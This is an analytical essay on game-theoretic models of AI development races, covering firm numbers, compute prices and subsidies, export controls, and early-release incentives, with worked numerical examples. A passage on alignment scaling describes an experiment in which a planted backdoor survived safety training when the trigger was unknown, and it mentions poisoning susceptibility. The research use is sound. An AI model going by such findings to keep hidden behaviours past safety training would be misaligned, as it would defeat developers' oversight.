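Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which extra teams can lower the risk. It occurs when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, their formula gives a risk of 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 1, the extra teams raise the risk as usual, from 56% to 72%.

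### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed compete for the same limited resources, such as computing power. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first but has less left for safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger part of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

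A small race shows how this can happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not the model from their paper, but it produces the same pattern. Suppose n firms share a pool of resources equally, and each spends a share v of its part on speed. If they spent the whole pool on speed, AGI would arrive after one year on average, and if they spent half, after two. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, and the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability v. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. Firm i's expected payoff is then

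[xᵢ(1 − 2vᵢ) − Σxⱼvⱼ]/(0.1 + X)

Here x is a firm's speed, v/n, and X is the total speed of all the firms. The term xᵢ(1 − 2vᵢ) covers the case in which firm i wins, and the sum covers catastrophes that its rivals cause. The denominator shrinks the payoff if AGI is a long way off. Letting each firm choose its most profitable v gives these equilibria:

| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk with ten times the resources |
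|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 0.71 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 0.17 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 years | −0.13 | 28.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 3.4 years | −0.22 | 30.8% |

The fourth column shows a firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives, before it knows who has won. With two firms, each firm's 50% chance of the prize outweighs the danger. With five, each firm has only a 20% chance of the prize but shares fully in any catastrophe, so its expected payoff is worse than if nobody built AGI. The critical market size in this example is three. It grows with the value of the prize and would be four if safe AGI were worth 2.

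Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms keep racing beyond the critical size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains why in a summary published by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the example with five firms, each has an expected payoff of −0.09. If one firm stopped while the others carried on at the same speed, its payoff would fall to −0.19, because it would give up its chance of the prize and delay AGI only a little. If all five stopped, each would get 0.

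This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds in the same summary that firms may also support regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut back on safety. I find this plausible but hard to test, since an executive who only wanted to look responsible would say the same things.

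### Why extra resources can lower or raise the risk

In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but they make AGI safer below the critical market size and more dangerous above it. In the last column of the table, when resources are ten times greater, the risk falls with two firms, stays the same with three and rises with five.

In the example, this happens because a firm has two reasons to care about its speed. It wants to beat its rivals, and it also cares when AGI arrives, whoever builds it. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so firms have a reason to spend on speed to get it sooner. If resources are plentiful, AGI will come soon anyway, so getting it slightly sooner is worth little and the firms can move some spending to safety.

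With five firms, AGI's arrival is bad for each firm on average, so each has a reason to hold back in order to delay it. Plentiful resources weaken this reason too, because a firm that holds back gains very little time if its rivals are about to finish, so it spends a larger share on speed. With exactly three firms, no firm cares when AGI arrives, and more resources change only how soon it does.

A government limit on each firm's computing power would therefore always delay AGI, but in a market with few firms it might also make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the example, however, resources have a small effect on risk. Multiplying them by ten changes the risk by less than two percentage points with either two or five firms, while going from two firms to five changes it by about five points.

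### When the least careful firm sets the risk

A year earlier, one of that paper's economists published a model with nearly the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are the worst case and that additional competitors make development safer, as long as the prize is not too large.

Polborn starts from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether it would depended on physical facts that nobody knew for certain. The model also has an unknown critical level of power, and if any firm's technology exceeds it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and so more likely to win customers or a war, but they may take it past the critical level.

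Only the least restricted technology affects the risk. A firm that is more careful than its least careful rival could therefore loosen its restrictions to the rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. So all firms end up equally careless, even if they value the prize differently.

To see how careless firms are, suppose n of them have the same restrictions and one considers making its technology 1% more powerful. Let P be the value of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe.

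- Its chance of winning is 1/n, and this rises by α(n − 1)/n² percentage points. The parameter α measures how strongly power decides the contest. The expected gain is this increase multiplied by P.
- The chance of surviving falls by ε percent, where ε depends on how close the firms already are to the danger. A catastrophe costs the firm 1 plus its expected prize of P/n.

The firm holds back if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Dividing both by 1 + P/n gives the condition

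α × (n − 1)P/(n(n + P)) ≤ ε

The fraction on the left measures firms' incentive to be reckless. When it rises, firms loosen their restrictions until the danger is high enough to deter them from loosening further.

| Prize relative to loss | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With a single developer the pull is zero, because there is no rival to beat. Adding a second firm therefore always makes development riskier. A third firm raises the pull exactly when P is above 1, a fourth only when P is above 5, and a fifth only when P is above 11. Beyond two firms, the direction of the forecast therefore depends on the size of the prize, even within a single model.

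An extra firm has two opposing effects on recklessness. It makes a small increase in power less likely to decide the contest, which discourages recklessness. It also reduces the prize that each firm can expect if everyone survives, so each has less to lose from a catastrophe. This second effect can be stronger than the first if the prize is large. It hardly matters if the prize is small, because most of what a firm would lose is its survival, which is worth the same however many rivals it has.

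Polborn considers P below 1 a mild assumption. At P = 1, a firm would be indifferent between safety without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, almost everyone would refuse the toss. But Polborn also applies the model to lesser disasters, such as AI quickly replacing most jobs. A company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment in such a disaster, so P could easily be above 1 for them, and a third or fourth competitor could make matters worse.

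Even where extra firms reduce the risk, it can remain high. In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe rises linearly as restrictions loosen. With a prize worth a tenth of the loss and α at 30, the formula gives a 42% risk with two firms and 32% with five. When α is 30, a 1% gain in power raises a firm's odds against an equal rival by about a third. With α at 3, the risks are 6.7% and 4.5%.

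The result also depends on how much the newcomer values winning. Only the highest P among the firms matters for the equilibrium, and Polborn holds that value fixed while adding firms. If a third firm joins two firms that each have a P of 0.5, the pull falls from 0.100 to 0.095 when the newcomer's P is also 0.5. The benefit disappears when the newcomer's P is 0.53, and the pull rises to 0.167 when it is 1. Newcomers in a real market will not all value winning equally, and each one might value it more than any existing firm does. I therefore don't expect entry to make an industry safer in practice, even if Polborn's other assumptions hold.

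Another reason for caution is that Polborn's result about the number of firms concerns the safest equilibrium, which firms might reach if they move one after another and can see what the others have done. Complete recklessness by every firm is also always an equilibrium in this model, because a firm that became more careful alone would lose ground without making anybody safer. Adding firms has no effect in that equilibrium.

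### What produces the disagreement

In Polborn's original model, the least careful firm determines the risk. Suppose instead that only the winner's technology can cause a catastrophe, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and that everything else stays the same. A firm then suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. Adding firms reduces both the gain from carelessness and the expected harm to the careless firm, and the pull becomes (n − 1)P/(n(1 + P)), which rises with n for any prize.

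A third possibility is that every firm adds to the danger and each is responsible for 1/n of it. A firm that loosens its restrictions then raises the total risk by only a fraction of what it would if all firms did the same. The pull is (n − 1)P/(n + P), which also always rises with n. With P at 0.5, the three assumptions give:

| Source of the danger | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
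| The least careful firm | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| The winner only | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| All firms, 1/n each | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.364 |

Although the prize, the contest and the loss from a catastrophe are the same, the forecast changes direction because the assumptions differ in how much of the extra danger a careless firm has to take into account. If the least careful firm determines the overall risk, a firm that loosens its restrictions faces the whole increase, however many rivals it has. Under the other two assumptions, that firm faces a smaller share of the increase as the number of firms grows.

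Whether new firms share a fixed pool of resources or bring their own makes little difference to how much entry raises the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, whereas extra firms in Polborn's model take nothing from the existing ones. In the earlier race, going from two firms to five raises the risk from 22.1% to 27.3% if the pool is fixed, and to 28.0% if each newcomer brings as many resources as the first two firms had. The distinction matters more for token prices when chips are scarce, because it determines whether entry lowers them or raises them slightly.

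Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power and still finds that competition increases the danger. Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research before dangerous models arrive.

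A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures the danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period, and calls the required reduction the hurdle. In the main version, each of n developers contributes 1/n of the danger, so the hurdle rises as developers enter:

| Developers | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
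|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The size of the jumps in this table is much less certain than their direction. Gan takes the row for three developers largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend 50% on research. The other two rows follow from that choice. Four developers stop at 95% because Gan reserves the other 5% for safety.

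Gan also tries a version in which each developer creates a fixed amount of danger, so that a newcomer adds to the total instead of taking over part of it. The part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is then proportional to Polborn's fraction, with a prize equal to three times a developer's value without it. Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five developers. Each developer is therefore more careful with five developers in the market than with three, as Polborn's condition predicts for a prize of that size. Total risk still rises with every newcomer from one developer to five, because each newcomer is another possible source of catastrophe.

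A forecast that each developer will be more careful is therefore different from a forecast that the world will be safer. The two coincide in Polborn's model only because the danger has a single cause that is the same for every firm. If the least careful firm is below the critical level, so are all the others, and adding more firms at that level does not increase the danger.

Some risks from AI might be shared by all developers. If they all train their models by the same method, and models trained that way become uncontrollable above some level of ability, the developer that goes furthest would discover this for everyone. Other risks are specific to one company. Thieves might steal a model from one developer, or an engineer might give one company's system access it should not have. More developers mean more opportunities for such incidents, even if each company is slightly more careful.

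The assumption that only the winner matters suits a race that ends when the first developer succeeds. It fits the present market less well, because many companies sell capable models at the same time. I think Gan's version with a fixed danger for each developer is closest to how AI companies operate now, and in that version adding developers makes a catastrophe more likely. My choice of version rests on a judgement about where the danger comes from, which none of these papers measures.

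Gan describes one condition under which the number of developers doesn't matter. If all developers publish their research findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and each developer's research moves the whole industry towards the danger. Each then chooses as if it were deciding for everyone, whether there are three developers or ten. Real open-weight releases fall short of this condition because they are delayed and developers keep some of their research private.

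### Which competitors to count

The predicted effect of changing the number of competitors also depends on who counts as a competitor. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), models a race between two countries. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or speeds up by putting less effort into reducing risks. The report assumes that governments guide firms' choices, so the number of developers within a country makes no difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two players, the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may take part in the real race.

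The distinction matters for mergers. Suppose five developers with a P of 0.5 compete, and governments merge them into one American and one Chinese company. If the least careful firm sets the risk, the merger raises the pull towards recklessness from 0.073 to 0.100, because the pull is strongest with two firms. If only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the same merger lowers the pull from 0.267 to 0.167. Merging all five into one would reduce it to zero in both cases, but would require a joint project between the two countries. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

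A cautious public developer would also raise the number of competitors by one. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could improve the overall outcome by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The forecast again depends on which developer determines the risk. If it is the winner, a public project helps whenever it wins, and perhaps also by changing its rivals' behaviour. If it is the least careful developer, a careful newcomer can help only by making the others less reckless.

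The number of developers can determine whether rivals slow down when one developer does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if a firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by also slowing down only if the ratio of the prize to a developer's value without it is greater than n(n − 2), where n is the number of developers. Any prize is large enough with two developers, but it must be more than 3 times that value with three and more than 8 times with four.

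Gan sets the prize at exactly 3 times that value, so with three developers a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With four, it would give the others a reason to speed up, but they already spend as much on research as the model allows. But if one of three developers cuts its research drastically, from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to make the same cut, the risk would fall to 6%.

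## A change in the price of computing power

Governments can change the price of computing power more easily than they can change the number of developers. Chip taxes, data-centre subsidies and export controls all affect what developers pay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources make AI safer in small markets and more dangerous in large ones. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) mostly studies a market of two firms. In its model, whether cheaper computing power makes AI safer or more dangerous depends on how much harder it is to make more capable systems safe.

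### Dividing computing power between performance and safety

Each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve its system's performance, p, and an amount Xₛ to improve its safety, s:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. If it uses 1% more computing power for performance, performance rises by β percent, and α is the equivalent percentage for safety. The last parameter, θ, measures the safety-performance tradeoff. When performance rises by 1%, safety falls by θ percent unless the developer does more safety work. A negative θ would mean that more capable systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this could happen where buyers want both performance and safety, as with self-driving cars.

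Experiments with neural networks support the first equation, since performance tends to follow a power law in computing power. There was much less evidence for the second when the paper came out.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of total performance, so a firm that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster, and the others receive nothing. After a disaster there is no prize, and each developer loses d. With σ as the probability that no disaster happens, a developer's expected payoff is

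σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

Safety s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, whoever wins, so two developers with s = 9 have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of avoiding one. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and the chance of avoiding one is 90%. Each developer's payoff if it wins is then calculated using its own safety.

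### When dearer computing makes AI safer

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that if a developer doubles both Xₛ and Xₚ, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, this growth lowers the odds when the tradeoff is steep (a factor of 0.84 at θ = 1.5) and raises them when it is shallow (a factor of 1.19 at θ = 0.5).

A higher price makes developers buy less computing power for both purposes, which reverses the effect. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price raises safety if and only if θ > α/β, under either way of adding up the risk. They reverse this condition in their introduction, but the formal claim and the algebra both match the version given here.

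This example uses invented numbers in the main version of the model. A disaster costs each developer half as much as the prize is worth, α and β are 0.5, and A and B are set so that each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster at the original price. The combined risk is then 19%.

| Tradeoff, θ | Risk at half the price | Risk at the original price | Risk at double the price |
|---|---|---|---|
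| 0.5 | 17.2% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.5 | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% |

The changes are small given how much the price moves. If developers halved both inputs when the price doubled, the odds of safety at θ = 1.5 would rise from 9 to 10.7. The odds rise only to 9.7 because developers respond to the added safety by shifting some of their budget towards performance.

Safety improves in this case even though developers do less safety work. At θ = 1.5, doubling the price of computing power cuts the amount they use for safety by 52% and for performance by 45%. Risk falls because the less capable systems need much less safety work. Someone who looked only at developers' safety budgets would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

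Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with a general formula. Their program updates each developer's choice in response to the other's last choice until neither choice changes, and they tested each claim on a selection of parameter values. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. The boundary in the price claim is easy to confirm by hand, though. When θ equals α/β, safety depends only on the ratio of Xₛ to Xₚ, and the price cancels out of the equations that determine that ratio.

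The model does not let developers enter or leave, but a steep rise in the price of computing power might drive one of two firms out, removing both the race and one source of disaster. The equations are not useful for this case because they imply that a lone developer would win the prize with any performance above zero, and so would have almost no reason to make its system capable.

### Subsidies to one developer

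A government or a cloud provider could also offer cheap computing power to one developer only. In the example with θ at 1.5, the rival continues to pay the original price:

| Price for the subsidised developer | Its chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 19.0% |
| 50% of original | 56% | 19.3% |
| 10% of original | 69% | 18.6% |
| 1% of original | 82% | 15.2% |

A moderate discount on computing power for one developer slightly increases the risk of disaster. The race remains close, and the subsidised developer uses part of the discount to build a more capable system, which is harder to make safe. A 99% discount leaves the rival hardly able to compete, and the subsidised developer then puts 88% of its computing power into safety, compared with 50% before. Jensen and colleagues found that the risk approaches zero as one developer's price of computing power approaches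 zero, provided that a disaster leaves the developers worse off.

Discounts of that size are hard to imagine for a firm that spends billions of dollars on computing. The result also requires a prize of fixed size. If a developer values capability for its own sake, for example because it wants advanced AI sooner, it may keep improving performance after its rival has fallen behind.

When one developer is more productive, meaning that it gets more performance from the same computing power, the safer choice of which to subsidise depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster. If both can cause one and θ is low, a subsidy to the leader widens the gap and the weaker firm cuts corners to stay in the race, so helping the weaker firm is safer. If both can cause one and θ is high, a close race is the greater danger, so helping the leader is safer. But in an example where the leader is twice as productive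 and the subsidy halves the recipient's price of computing power, Jensen and colleagues found that giving no subsidy was safest at the highest values of θ. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the leader is the better choice for any θ above −1.

Subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire. In one version of the model, the developers disagree about A, and the cautious one believes that safety takes more work. Subsidising it is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is far easier and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the disagreement is smaller, giving the same subsidy to the less cautious firm may do more good.

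Caution can also mean that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster (a higher d). For many parameter values, it is then better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because it reacts more strongly to competition and gives up more safety than its rival when it falls behind. A discount for the rival pushes the less cautious developer to reduce safety, while a discount of its own eases that pressure.

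### Whether safety work gets dearer as models improve

Nobody has directly measured the three parameters in the condition θ > α/β, but the condition depends only on how much computing power for safety a developer must add to keep s constant as it adds computing power for performance. Xₛ has to increase in proportion to Xₚ^(θβ/α), so the tradeoff is steep enough if a 1% increase in computing power for performance requires more than a 1% increase in computing power for safety.

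*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates how the effort needed to reduce a fault to a fixed level grows with model size. One analysis used public data on Pythia, a family of small research models. The others used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

| Fault to correct | Model family | Extra effort for a 1% larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Being fooled by adversarial inputs | Pythia | 0.60% |
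| False answers | Qwen2.5 | −0.05% |
| Risky stated dispositions | Qwen2.5 | 0.48% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes) | Qwen2.5 | 0.89% |

All four figures are below 1, although Canale classifies sycophancy as undetermined because the estimate is too imprecise. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data, so training them takes computing power roughly in proportion to their size. A developer that follows the usual advice for efficient training increases the data along with the model, so a model 1% larger takes about 2% more computing power to train. If the effort depends only on size, the figures for such a developer would be about half as large when measured against computing power.

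Taken at face value, these estimates put θ below α/β, the range in which more expensive chips make AI more dangerous. But larger models may behave differently, since the growth rate for false answers and risky dispositions rose towards 1 among the largest models tested. Canale also proves that if a developer has to correct several faults whose costs grow at different steady rates, a trend fitted to small models underestimates the growth for large ones. The fastest-growing cost eventually makes up most of the total, so an average across faults would be the wrong input for the model.

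The fault most like a disaster has no estimate. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and then tried to remove it. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough, but safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes. A developer worried about losing control of a system faces the harder case, because it does not know what to look for.

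The earlier studies that Canale reviews have equally mixed results. Larger models were more sycophantic and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data, but better at judging how likely their answers were to be right. Training on human feedback reduced the general ability of models below about 10 billion parameters and improved that of models with 13 and 52 billion. These findings don't establish θ for the most capable models of 2026, and Canale makes no claim about them.

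*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's training data and has only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. That amounts to a higher A (more safety from the same computing power), though such results can easily be mistaken for evidence about θ. To learn about θ, researchers would have to apply the method to models of several sizes and see whether the cost of reaching the same level of safety rises faster than the cost of training.

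### What developers pay for chips

Rents for AI chips fell until late 2025 and then rose sharply. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives past prices for the H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers still use. Renting one on a one-year contract cost between $2.65 and $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, and between $2.10 and $2.70 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rebound to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation, and to high memory prices, which led some data-centre operators to postpone new servers.

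Posted prices did not reflect much of this. The firm's composite index for the H100 stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, even though chips for immediate rental sold out in February. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so chips become unavailable during a shortage. For a developer that can't get chips at the posted price, the effective price of computing power is higher than price indexes show.

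GPU rents continued to rise in 2026. Between January and October, they rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. These figures come from the data company Ornn and were published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Prices changed direction again in November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. In NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則* reports that three index providers described rents as fairly stable, though their data come mostly from smaller cloud companies. Large AI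 developers usually sign private contracts for four or five years, so none of these series shows what they pay on average.

The model sets the winner's prize at 1, so r is the price of computing power relative to that prize, and even an accurate figure for rent would not be enough to measure it. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $25 billion a few months later, while one-year H100 rents rose by almost 40% between October and March. If revenue is a fair guide to the prize, the price of computing power rose in dollars but fell by about half relative to the prize. In the earlier table, halving the price raises risk if the tradeoff is steep, and that result applies here provided that the loss from a disaster has grown along with the prize.

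Developers' spending also suggests a growing prize. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the numerical example, developers buy about half as much computing when its price doubles, so their total spending on it changes by no more than 3%, and a price rise can't account for growth as large as Anthropic's.

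### Forecasting the effect of a chip tax or an export control

A chip tax affects safety in this model only if it changes what developers pay. When all existing chips are in use, their rent depends on what renters will bid, so a tax on chip owners comes out of the owners' profits at first. Rents rise later if owners respond by installing fewer chips. The jump in memory prices worked this way when operators postponed new servers. A forecast therefore needs the sign of θ − α/β and estimates of pass-through and of how fast the supply of chips responds.

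An export control can raise the price of computing power for the developers it targets and slightly lower it for others. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 internationally fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. New American restrictions also left Asian data centres with capacity they had intended for Chinese customers. The data centres offered it to American buyers, and the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

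Suppose one of the two developers in the numerical example pays 4.7 times the original price for computing power, which is the ratio between the two rack prices. The risk of disaster falls from 19% to about 17% if θ is 1.5 and rises to about 21% if θ is 0.5. The true price gap is probably smaller, because many Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their services for other customers, a restriction that would widen the gap again.

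Forecasters would also have to consider what developers can use in place of chips. Computing power is the model's only input, chosen partly because firms can adjust it faster than their research staff. A developer facing a chip tax could hire more engineers to write efficient software, and performance would then fall by less than the model predicts. The tax might also drive small developers out of the market, and the effect of fewer competitors on risk is disputed.

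In this example, a seller could lower the risk without knowing θ by discounting only the computing power that developers use for safety. If the discount is half the price, the risk falls from 19% to 16.8% with θ at 1.5 and to 15.5% with θ at 0.5. The discount would be hard to enforce because the same chips serve both safety and performance, and a seller can't easily tell which one a customer has in mind. Jensen and colleagues propose studying contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for a discount. Such a contract would have to specify a way of measuring safety that both sides accept.

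## First-mover advantage, similar models and early release

In Choi and colleagues' release game, two firms each choose whether to release an AI model in the first of two periods or test it before deciding. The first-mover advantage gives each firm a reason to release early, but each also has a reason to wait, because a rival's earlier release would show whether similar models are dangerous.

Each firm's model is unsafe with probability λ, and neither firm knows at the start whether its own is. A firm selling alone earns 1 per period if its model is safe, and all other amounts are measured in this unit. If its model is unsafe, the firm earns nothing and pays L for the accident it causes. If both firms are selling, each has half the market, so a safe model earns 1/2 and an unsafe one costs its firm L/2.

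A firm that releases in the first period learns by the end of that period whether its model is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the model and pays nothing more. A firm that waits tests its model in private. The tests never fail a safe model, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability β. The firm can then release in the second period, but if its rival is already selling a safe model, the rival keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market.

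The game has two more parameters. The weight δ is how much second-period profit counts relative to first-period profit, and the correlation ρ is how closely the firms' risks are linked. At ρ = 0, one model's safety is independent of the other's, and at ρ = 1 the models are either both safe or both unsafe.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons for the first-mover advantage. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, a strong model helps its developer program the next one, and customers lose time and personal settings when they switch. They also cite research suggesting that user data gives less of an advantage when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping.

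### When testing catches every unsafe model

If β is 1, a firm that waits learns everything it needs to know about its own model, and early release has no value as an experiment. A firm that sells alone in the first period expects to earn

E = (1 − λ) − λL

in that period. If E is positive, both firms release at once, which also gives them the highest combined profit. If E is negative, they would earn most together by testing first, but a firm that goes early gains a larger share of the later market. That gain is worth

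G = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2)

The product of the first two brackets is the probability that both models are safe, the only case in which a head start matters. Whatever release date a firm chose, it sells nothing in the second period if its own model is unsafe, and it has the whole second-period market if only its rival's model is unsafe. When both models are safe, releasing early gives the firm a share of k instead of 1/2 if its rival waited, and 1/2 instead of 1 − k if its rival also released early. The gain in market share is k − 1/2 in both cases.

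Releasing early therefore changes a firm's profit by E + G if its rival waits. If its rival also releases early, the change is E/2 + G, because the two firms split the first-period loss. This gives the following forecasts when E is negative:

- If G is greater than |E|, both firms release early whatever they expect of each other. This is a race to the bottom.
- If G is less than |E|/2, both firms wait.
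- If G is between the two, each firm wants to do what the other does, so both releasing and both waiting are equilibria.

Suppose that λ is 0.3, L is 3, δ is 1 and k is 0.8. Then E is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.20, and the firms' expected profits over both periods are:

| First-period choices | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.303 each | 0.261 each |
| Both test | 0.403 each | 0.361 each |
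| One releases, one tests | 0.381 and 0.224 | 0.364 and 0.157 |

At ρ = 0.5, G is 0.179. A firm earns more by testing if it expects its rival to test (0.403 against 0.381), and more by releasing if it expects its rival to release (0.303 against 0.224). Choi and colleagues call early release in this case a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At ρ = 0.9, G is 0.204, and releasing is more profitable whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore release early, and each earns 0.10 less than if both had waited.

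At ρ = 0.5, a public promise to test first would prevent the race if the rival believed it, because neither firm wants to release early alone. At ρ = 0.9, each firm would gain by breaking such a promise, but only by 0.004, so even a small penalty would remove the incentive.

Raising L to 4 lowers E to −0.50. Half of that loss is 0.25, and G cannot exceed 0.21 in this example even at ρ = 1, so both firms wait. When L is below 2.33, E is positive and neither firm has a reason to wait. At ρ = 0.5, the race is the only equilibrium when L is between 2.33 and 2.93, either outcome is possible between 2.93 and 3.52, and both firms wait when L is above 3.52.

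The race also occurs only within a narrow range of risk. With L back at 3 and ρ at 0.5, it is the only equilibrium when the chance of an unsafe model is between 25% and 29.5%, and it remains possible up to 33%. Above 33%, both firms test first, provided that they know how dangerous the models are and expect to pay for the damage.

### How similar the leading models are

Raising the correlation ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves each model's own risk at 30% but increases the chance that both models are safe from 59.5% to 67.9%. A firm is therefore more likely to face a competitor that a head start would hold back. Choi and colleagues conclude that a race becomes more likely as developers' technologies become more alike.

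This effect is limited. Going from no correlation to perfect correlation multiplies G by 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.43 when λ is 0.3 but only 1.05 when λ is 0.05. The early firm's later share, k, matters more, since raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles G at any level of correlation.

Models from different developers make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the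 two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a shared basic design as possible causes.

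ρ concerns whether two whole models are unsafe, so these figures do not estimate it. Two models could give the same wrong answers in an exam while only one helps a user build a weapon. Even if the forecasting correlations carried over to ρ, the forecast would be sensitive to the estimate, because in the example the race becomes the only equilibrium when ρ is above 0.84.

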